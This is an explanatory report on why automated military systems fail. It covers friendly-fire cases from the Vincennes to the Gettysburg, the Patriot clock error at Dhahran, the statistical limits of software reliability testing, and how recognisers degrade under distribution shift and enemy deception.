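USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles to defend a fleet against many attackers at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing along a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code.

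But a sailor also reported a military code, which the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought he had probably left his equipment set to listen at the airfield's range and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Less than four minutes after the captain first saw the aircraft as a possible threat, he ordered two missiles fired. All 290 people on the aircraft died.

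Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed human error under stress. Once the crew expected a fighter, they interpreted later information to fit that belief. But the inquiry also recommended changes to the displays. The large screens did not show altitude beside the aircraft's symbol. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare numbers over time on a small display, which is easy in an office but much harder with guns firing overhead.

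Later analysts have suggested another possible cause. Aegis gave the airliner a track number, replaced it when the ship merged its data with a nearby vessel's, and later reused the old number for a different aircraft. A crew member who asked about the old number could have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the mistake is hard to classify as either human error or design error. The Navy was also investigating itself in the inquiry, and Iran never accepted its account. The recorded evidence that the airliner was climbing is much stronger than the evidence for why the crew misread it.

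### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, also carries Aegis. In December 2024 it ran air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were firing drones and missiles at ships. On the night of 21–22 December, the Houthis fired back hours after American jets attacked targets in Yemen, sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. The carrier's aircraft were returning to land at about the same time.

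The cruiser relied on its radar, IFF and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, and IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

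Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's systems labeled two approaching F/A-18s "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain decided to engage. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its two crew members ejected, and another passed a plane's length or two behind the second. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

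Nobody died. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him, but also found that his team had failed to help him and that people at several levels could have prevented the shot. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. They over-relied on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They seem to have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even though the machines had been visibly unreliable for weeks.

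The cruiser and the carrier group also had little experience operating together. They had done so on only seven of the 45 days before the accident, and the *Gettysburg* took no part in planning that night's strikes.

Some of the causes are better established than others. The Navy released a heavily redacted report, so most of the detail above comes from passages that journalists quoted. In its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people willing to challenge a bad decision) and weak cohesion across the group. It named no equipment fault, but officials told reporters at a briefing that Aegis had software problems, that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on corrections since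 the accident. The briefing is good evidence that software contributed, but not of how much. A sceptic might reasonably suspect that the Navy was more willing to blame the sailors than the equipment in its written summary.

It is unclear whether the Navy punished the captain. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, which sounds like a punishment, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that he left after a standard two-year tour. The redacted report does not settle the matter.

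Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, also criticised himself for failing to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Suppose IFF fails for one hour in twenty and Link 16 for one hour in ten. If the failures are independent, both will be down together for only one hour in 200, and each fault may look tolerable alone. By that December, however, both systems had been failing repeatedly, the crew was new to the group and missiles were arriving. The admiral could have learned very little about the risk that night from separate estimates of each fault made in calmer months.

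### Two accidents whose causes remain unsettled

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Either a computer or a human operator could aim the gun. Some early news stories described it as a robot out of control, and people still cite the accident in arguments about autonomous weapons.

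According to press reports of the South African military's inquiry, the accident happened because a small pin sheared. Accounts differ on whether the gun was under manual or automatic control, and on whether the pin broke because of poor maintenance or poor design. No public evidence establishes that software chose the direction of fire or that a sensor mistook the soldiers for a target. The accident therefore reveals little about autonomy, but it is good evidence that a powered gun needs physical stops to prevent it from swinging towards its own side.

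The Kuwaiti shootdown of March 2026 may matter more. During the American war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in one incident, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the aircraft by mistake during an Iranian attack, and that the cause was under investigation. No findings appear to have become public by early December.

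Press reports disagree about what shot down the US F-15s in Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which would probably make it a pilot's error. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* described a consensus that a Patriot was responsible. If it was, the next question is whether the weaknesses of 2003 had returned. But blaming AI is premature until investigators establish which weapon fired.

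### Where the failures came from

| Case | Equipment and software | Setting | Interface | Procedure | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad; failed IFF | Thousands of friendly flights, few missiles | No cockpit warning of the IFF fault | Missing codes; routes that ignored Patriot sites | Trust the system; little practice with false alarms |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Jet classified as a ballistic missile | As for the Tornado | Displays ill suited to the conditions | Largely automatic operation | Trust the system |
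| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No fault found in Aegis | An airliner near a gun battle | Climb or descent hard to see | Contradictory reports left unresolved | Stress and expectation overcame the data |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF, Link 16 and some Aegis software | Jets landing during an attack | Crew unaware that IFF was down | Late cease-fire; cruiser absent from the planning | Too little time with the carrier group |
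| Oerlikon, 2007 | Probably a mechanical fault | Guns and soldiers side by side | Not established | Not established | Not established |

No inquiry into the four air defence cases traced the loss to a coding error alone. Software contributed to at least three, but in the Tornado's case it correctly applied a bad rule. The setting mattered in all four, because friendly or civilian aircraft were flying where the crews expected missiles.

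Officials could have found some of these causes before fielding. For example, they could have had jets with their IFF switched off make ordinary descents past a Patriot, and checked how its computer classified them. Other causes appear only after fielding. No design review could have revealed that one battery's radios would still be in transit when the war began. Commanders therefore have to notice when a weapon no longer has the support its approval assumed, because it is then outside its operating envelope even though the weapon itself hasn't changed.

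The accidents give only limited support to the idea of a human fail-safe. People approved the shots at the Tornado, the airliner and the two jets the *Gettysburg* fired at. In each case somebody had, or could have had, information that contradicted the threat assessment, but it didn't reach the person deciding or didn't persuade him. A human who sees only the computer's label, and has a minute to accept or reject it, adds much less protection than the phrase "human in the loop" implies. Scharre's stronger point is about how far the damage spreads, and people may have helped to limit it. The *Gettysburg*'s crew never fired at the third jet, though nobody can know whether an automatic system would have.

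More human control can also leave a crew too little time to respond. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, imagines an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to wait for an operator's permission. The crew have less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact, and they lose the ship. The scenario's point about time is sound, and it explains why the Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks call for largely automatic operation. Montgomery proposes making the machine's behaviour predictable and traceable enough to deserve trust. The crews of 2003 trusted machines that did not meet that standard.

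### How far the evidence goes

Five investigated cases in nearly forty years are too few to support a failure rate. Even the two Patriot shootdowns could reflect good or bad luck. If a war of that size produced one such accident on average, two or more would still happen about a quarter of the time. If the average were five, two or fewer would happen about an eighth of the time. (Both figures assume that accidents strike independently, which is doubtful when every battery runs the same software.)

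The accident rate also depends on what the accidents are compared with. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine ballistic missiles, so on those counts nearly one target in five was friendly. Set against 41,000 coalition sorties, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. Neither is a general reliability figure for Patriot. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, an American official said that the *Gettysburg*'s carrier group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around the time of the accident, but that count covers only one group on one night. No military publishes a full record of correct engagements, mistaken ones, and occasions when a crew rightly held fire. Without all three, nobody outside can tell whether automation made these weapons safer or more dangerous than the alternative.

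The known cases are also a skewed sample, because inquiries tend to follow when a weapon kills its own side's personnel or a planeload of civilians. If a loitering munition strikes a farmer's lorry in contested territory, there may be no recording, no investigator and no state willing to find out what happened. The public inquiries here are American, British and South African, and there is nothing comparable from Russia or China.

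These systems classified targets mainly with hand-written rules, so the Board could read the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. An inquiry into a mistake by machine-learned software might not be able to find the fault this way.

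## How reliable can complex software be shown to be?

Testers can measure how often software fails, even if nobody can read its rules, by running it many times in conditions like those it will meet and counting the failures. But the lower the failure rate they want to demonstrate, the more runs they need, and the lowest rates that engineers ask for would require more runs than anyone could complete.

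### Faults that are there from the start

Software doesn't wear out with use as a gun barrel does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that a program's faults are present from the first day to the last. Strictly speaking, the program either meets its specification or it doesn't. It appears to fail at random because its inputs arrive at random, and a fault takes effect only when particular inputs arrive while the program is in a particular internal state.

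Engineers can't build a safety margin into software as they do with bridges. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will hold twenty, but software that follows fifty aircraft correctly may still lose one of three if two of them cross at an awkward moment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and seldom from too much of a stress that engineers could identify and measure.

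### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged the missile. GAO's audit, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to the way Patriot's computer calculated time.

When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer ignored everything outside that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer treated it as a Scud.

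Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, kept 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. The computer scientist Skeel works out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the stored number was too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the clock was wrong by 360,000 ÷ 2^20 = 0.3433 seconds. Because a Scud travels at about five times the speed of sound, that error moved the gate a long way.

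| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target would lie outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

An error of one part in a million should have been harmless because, as Skeel notes, tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times are slightly wrong in the same way, the errors cancel. They stopped cancelling because programmers had written a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but hadn't inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error went into the prediction. The audit does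 not mention this incomplete change, and the only source Skeel gives for it is "further inquiries", but the size of the error is hard to explain without it.

The failure therefore depended on a half-finished update, a very fast target and a Patriot battery left running for days. The system's designers had expected it to face slower aircraft and cruise missiles, and to operate for only a few hours in one place. Testers who restarted the computer before each trial could have run thousands of trials without seeing the fault.

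The army did have a warning. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear of shutting the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed the gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. American officials assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for that long, but wrote a correction anyway. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late. (A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.)

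### Why nobody can test every combination

Even a tiny program has too many possible inputs to test them all. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used a specification for a simple anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One of its inputs is a table that tells it whether to join each pair of conditions with "and", join them with "or", or ignore the pair. Fifteen conditions make 105 pairs, so there are 3^105 possible tables, or about 10^50, before counting the possible radar points. A computer that tried a billion tables a second would need about 4 × 10^33 years to try them all.

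Most of those tables probably exercise the program in much the same way, so testers take a sample, but a sample can easily miss a fault. In one of the programs in the experiment, a single wrong letter made it use the wrong coordinate of a point, and it failed on 1,297 of a million random inputs. It had already passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, which a program with that failure rate passes about 77% of the time.

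### How many trials without a failure?

Let p be the probability that a weapon fails in any one trial. The probability that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − p, and the probability that it gets through n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers want n to be large enough that a weapon with failure rate p would rarely get through by luck. If they want confidence C, "rarely" means with a probability of at most 1 − C:

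(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a navy wants 95% confidence that its boat-hunting gun will make an unintended engagement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. It needs 2,995 encounters with no unintended engagement (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), rounded up). For a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. At 95% confidence, the number is always close to 3 divided by the target rate. If the navy could stage twenty encounters a day, the first test would take five months and the second about four years.

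The 95% means that a gun with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass only one time in twenty, not that a gun that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If twenty manufacturers each submitted a gun with that rate, the navy should expect one of them to pass.

If the navy decides to tolerate one failure, it needs 4,742 trials for the 1 in 1,000 claim and 47,437 for the 1 in 10,000 claim, about 58% more than if it tolerated none. It must decide this before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,742 only after seeing one failure, a gun with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If engineers correct the fault instead, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier trials were of a different program.

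Allowing one failure still has an advantage, because the navy is then less likely to reject a reliable gun. A gun with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail at least once in 2,995 trials about 26% of the time, and the navy would reject it. In the longer test that allows one failure, the navy would reject the same gun only about 8% of the time.

### When the formula stops applying

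The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the navy ran all 2,995 in one calm week against the same dozen boats, each trial would test the gun on nearly the same problem, and together they would provide far less evidence than 2,995 independent trials. In combat, one bank of fog or one jammer can affect every gun in the fleet at once, so failures would occur in clusters, which the formula does not account for.

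The trials must also match the conditions of use, both in the kinds of situation and in how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on a program. In war, the enemy can also make a rare input common on purpose. (Why weapons behave differently away from the test range is the next subject.)

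The formula also does not apply if the software changes after the test. The army modified Patriot's software six times during the 1990–91 conflict. Strictly, each change reset the count of clean trials to zero, but no army at war would repeat thousands of trials for every update. Testers normally argue that most of the old evidence still counts because the change was small. This is a fair argument for a new screen colour, but Patriot's programmers also made a small change when they inserted a time conversion, and they missed some of the places that needed it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad correction can do.

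### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about aircraft and other systems on which lives directly depend. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

They also rejected the popular shortcut of correcting faults as they appear, plotting the improvement and extending the line. In one experimental program, the probability of failure fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

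Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they operate. A system that received one input a month and took a tenth of a second to process it would need only about 16 days of testing. Weapons seldom fire, but their tracking software receives far more inputs than this because it processes sensor data many times a second while they wait. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for every test, which often takes longer than running the test. A simulator can supply the right answers quickly, if the simulated world is enough like the real one.

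Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and revise it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen software run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the software therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

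Debugging brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults barely improves reliability, and the correction might introduce a worse one.

Neither paper rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have proved beforehand, by testing, that the switches would be this reliable.

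Weapons rarely have to meet a standard of one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, since the sophistication that protects them from the enemy also makes them harder to keep safe. But requirements can become strict when a force is large. If a navy has 1,000 guns and keeps each in automatic mode for 1,000 hours, it accumulates a million hours. To expect no more than one unintended engagement in that time, it needs a rate of one per million hours, and to show this with 95% confidence it needs about three million hours without one. That is 342 years for a single gun, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred guns running day and night. (What rate a state should accept is a separate question.)

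### Using evidence from outside the tests

Because testing alone is so slow, engineers try to add other evidence, and Bayesian methods let them do so. In the simplest version, a favourable prior belief counts as extra trials that the weapon has already passed. If the navy has good reason to treat its experience with an earlier gun as equivalent to 2,000 clean trials, it needs only about 1,000 new ones.

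Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an assessor wants even odds that software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor must be almost certain of the claim before the test begins. A good record on earlier projects helps justify that belief less than one might expect. If a team's methods have succeeded on all of n previous projects, and the assessor started without an opinion, the estimated chance of success on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight successes, the estimated chance that the ninth project will succeed is only 90%.

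Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. Writing from Britain's defence laboratory, he argues that quantifying software reliability matters for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks safety standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

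Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically, without counting trials, that a small piece of software meets its specification for every possible input. For Patriot's clock, a page of arithmetic could have shown how long the battery could safely run. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, for example, were wrong in 2003.

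Proof may be most useful for a simple device that monitors a complicated one. Suppose a gun's targeting software wrongly decides to fire in 1 of every 1,000 encounters outside the approved area. Engineers add a separate, very simple program that blocks all firing there, and they are 99% sure it has no faults. The probability that the gun will fire wrongly in such an encounter is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The calculation pessimistically assumes that the blocking program would never work if it had a fault, so the engineers don't have to show how the two programs' failures are related. A book chapter for engineers, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, describes the method as "pure arithmetic" once the assessor has the probabilities.

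The 99% figure still needs solid evidence. A simple guard can only enforce simple limits. It can stop a gun from firing at anything more than three kilometres from its ship, or switch the gun off after twenty minutes, but it can't tell a ferry from an attack boat.

### Several programs and a vote

Aircraft designers protect against a broken part by fitting three and letting the majority decide. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program separately. This greatly improves reliability if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and are run once a second. If failures are independent, the chance that two programs will be wrong together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

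Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities write the anti-missile program separately, then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced joint failures on only about 127 inputs.

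Several students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the chosen point in the middle. Littlewood and Strigini give a general reason to expect shared failures, which is that some inputs are harder than others. One program's failure on an input is therefore evidence that the input is hard and that another program will fail on it too.

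Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper was fairly cautious. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and the paper concluded that voting might provide less reliability than the theory predicted, not that voting was useless.

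Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when independence would predict about 115. Voting still cut failures about threefold, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed less than once in a million inputs, an improvement of several hundredfold.

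The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson, whose specification it was, had blamed the programmers' poor understanding of geometry and numerical methods, and believed none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, a military customer might gain more by having several people check the specification than by paying for a third program.

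### Learned software

The test-length formula doesn't depend on how a program works internally, so it applies equally well to machine-learned software. The other kinds of evidence are harder to obtain for such software. Engineers have no written rules to prove correct, and retraining makes trials of the old version weaker evidence about the new one. Two classifiers trained on similar images may also share mistakes, for much the same reason as the students did.

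Much of the recent research on this question concerns cars and language models, and it emphasizes the operational profile, meaning the situations a system will meet and how often it will meet each one. Suppose that software misidentifies 1 boat in 10,000 in open water and 1 in 100 in a crowded strait. With the same software, the error rate will be about 1 in 5,000 for a ship that meets 1% of its boats in the strait and about 1 in 200 for a ship that meets half of them there. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, whose reliability depends on who is using them.

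One response is to estimate performance separately for each situation, which is the aim of *CUBICS* (2026), a German-funded project on safety-relevant learned components. Separate estimates are more informative than an average, but they require much more testing. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten situations, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure in each, or nearly 30,000 in all.

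*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a Bayesian method. The assessor starts with a probability that a car's classifier already meets its safety target, and may have to support prior beliefs with earlier evidence from the same classifier, in the same configuration and kind of operation. The paper cites nuclear risk assessments as a model for turning expert opinion into probabilities that others can audit. Weapons programmes could use this method, but a new weapon has no operating record comparable to the one a car builds up in ordinary traffic.

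If the evidence doesn't justify a single figure, an assessor can give a range. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a method of this kind. After a short series of tests, "between 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000" would be a more honest summary than "1 in 3,000", though an official might find it less convenient. Even a range depends on the operational profile the assessor assumed. A car company can estimate this profile from traffic records, but a weapon's profile depends partly on what the enemy does.

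## Why can a weapon that passed its tests behave unpredictably in use?

A test shows how a weapon behaves under test conditions, which usually differ from those in war. The terrain and weather change, the enemy tries to deceive or jam the weapon, time passes between launch and attack, and other machines from the same side interfere. New surroundings and enemy deception or jamming mostly make a weapon worse at its task. Long missions and many friendly machines operating together can surprise a commander even when every machine works as designed.

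### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is about whether a system will perform its task as consistently as it did in tests. Operational predictability is about whether people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission.

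If the radar-hunting munition strikes a matching emitter 99 times out of 100 wherever it goes, its technical predictability is high. But the operator can't say which radar it will hit, because that depends on which enemy crews switch theirs on. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) states that the user of any autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen. A landmine is the extreme case, because pressure reliably sets it off but the soldier who buried it doesn't know who will step on it or in what year.

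Understandability is separate from predictability. A landmine is easy to understand, whereas engineers may be unable to explain why a learned recogniser labels a picture "tank". If the recogniser has labelled tanks correctly at one checkpoint for years, they can still predict fairly well what it will do there tomorrow. But without an explanation, they have only that record to go on, and it covers only one checkpoint. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable qualities. A weapon may be both predictable and understandable to one crew in one place, but neither to another crew elsewhere.

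Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, point out that predictability concerns incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* shows why this matters to soldiers. They can look out for errors found in testing, such as a camera that may mistake trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor takes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, they have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

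### When the surroundings change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a machine-learned system and the data it receives in use. It can cause errors when the system relies on a false clue, such as the churned mud in the earlier tank example. If testers use new photographs from the range where engineers took the training pictures, the mud still appears with the tanks and the recogniser scores well. In a wooded valley with no mud, the recogniser can rely only on what it learned about the tanks themselves, and something there may resemble the background of the training pictures without tanks. Rain, a replacement camera or a camouflage net can have the same effect. The recogniser still produces a label, which looks like any other unless engineers designed the system to flag unfamiliar scenes.

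Some of the clearest recent measurements of this problem come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes and works at night and through cloud. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from the air for China's National University of Defense Technology and tested ten recognition programs on the images. When the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best program identified the correct type 96.4% of the time. When the programs were trained on images of open ground, either sandstone or bare soil, and tested on images of a city, a factory and woodland, their accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%, and the program that had done best in the first test scored 19.5%.

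Not every change lowered the score this much, and the original score of 96.4% gave no indication of which ones would. The same program scored 89.2% after a switch to a different radar frequency band. But when the test used vehicles seen from directions missing from the training pictures, no program scored above 29%.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used the same collection to find out which parts of a picture a network relied on. Shaya trained networks on whole pictures, on pictures with the vehicle blanked out, and on pictures with everything except the vehicle blanked out. The training pictures all came from open ground, and the new scenes were again the city, the factory and the woodland.

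| What the network saw | New pictures of the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, a network that was shown no vehicles still identified the right one of 40 vehicle types three times out of four, whereas guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. In new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy by eight percentage points, which means the background had been leading the network to wrong answers.

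Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition programs were using the ground in MSTAR, an American set of radar pictures from the 1990s, to identify the ten military vehicles it shows. Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR. Shaya's network still scored 73% when only a thin frame of ground was left at the edge of each picture.

Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looked down. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. In another test, which imitated a reference library with gaps, most vehicles had training pictures at the test angle but a few did not. At a 45-degree gap, the network misidentified 89.5% of the pictures of those few as vehicles that the library did cover. It had no way to answer "unknown", and it did well on the covered vehicles, so a user would have had little reason to distrust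 it.

None of these figures can be used to predict how a real weapon would perform. The vehicles were civilian, and telling 40 types apart is harder than telling a tank from a car. A weapons developer would also train on more than two kinds of ground. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, though its 22.8% falls within the range that Liu and colleagues had published. The lesson that still applies to weapons is that a system can score very high on familiar ground and very low elsewhere.

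War makes this worse, according to UNIDIR's (2021) announcement of its report *Known Unknowns*, because an autonomous system needs field data that are complete, relevant, accurate and in line with the data used in development, and combat makes all four harder to achieve. The report concludes that some failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Kuntz (2025) argues that the Pentagon does not appear to be developing the tools it needs to assess the accuracy of military AI systematically, much less predict it. Without such tools, the best way to learn how well a recogniser will work in the valley is to test it there.

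### An enemy who adapts

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for the changes that most impair the weapon's performance. Enemy forces watch what it attacks, change how they look or behave, keep whatever works and tell other units. They may make a real target look harmless so that the weapon doesn't attack it. They may also make something harmless resemble a target, which wastes munitions and can kill civilians.

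A recogniser's consistency can help an enemy, because a trick that works once will work on every copy until engineers change the software. The enemy will then look for another trick, and the test report will be out of date because it describes the software before the change.

*Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book on military AI, describes an American research programme in which engineers spent six days training a detector on marines walking about. Eight marines then tried to reach the detector without setting it off. All eight succeeded, by moving in ways nobody had moved during the training or by hiding behind ordinary objects, and they didn't need to know anything about machine learning to do so. This is an anecdote about an early system, and a newer detector might well catch all eight.

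Jamming removes information that the weapon needs. If a drone loses its radio link, it follows whatever fallback its designers chose, such as carrying on, circling or returning home. If it also loses satellite navigation, it may have to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with distance. An error of 1% over 50 kilometres is 500 metres, which could put the drone on the wrong side of a road that marks the edge of its permitted area. The drone is behaving as designed throughout, but the commander may not know which fallback it is following or where the drone is.

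### What changes after launch

A commander who launches a weapon relies on what he or she knows about the area it is sent to, and that knowledge gets older during the flight. Much more can change during the hours that a loitering munition may spend circling than in the time a rifle bullet takes to arrive.

The longer a weapon operates after launch, the more likely it is to encounter objects that weren't there when the commander decided to use it, even if its recogniser works as well as it did at launch. Suppose reconnaissance shows no civilian vehicles in an area, and that they normally arrive at random, at an average of two an hour. The chance that none has arrived after t hours is e^(−2t). This is about 72% after ten minutes but only about one in 400 after three hours, by which time the commander should assume that the area is no longer free of them.

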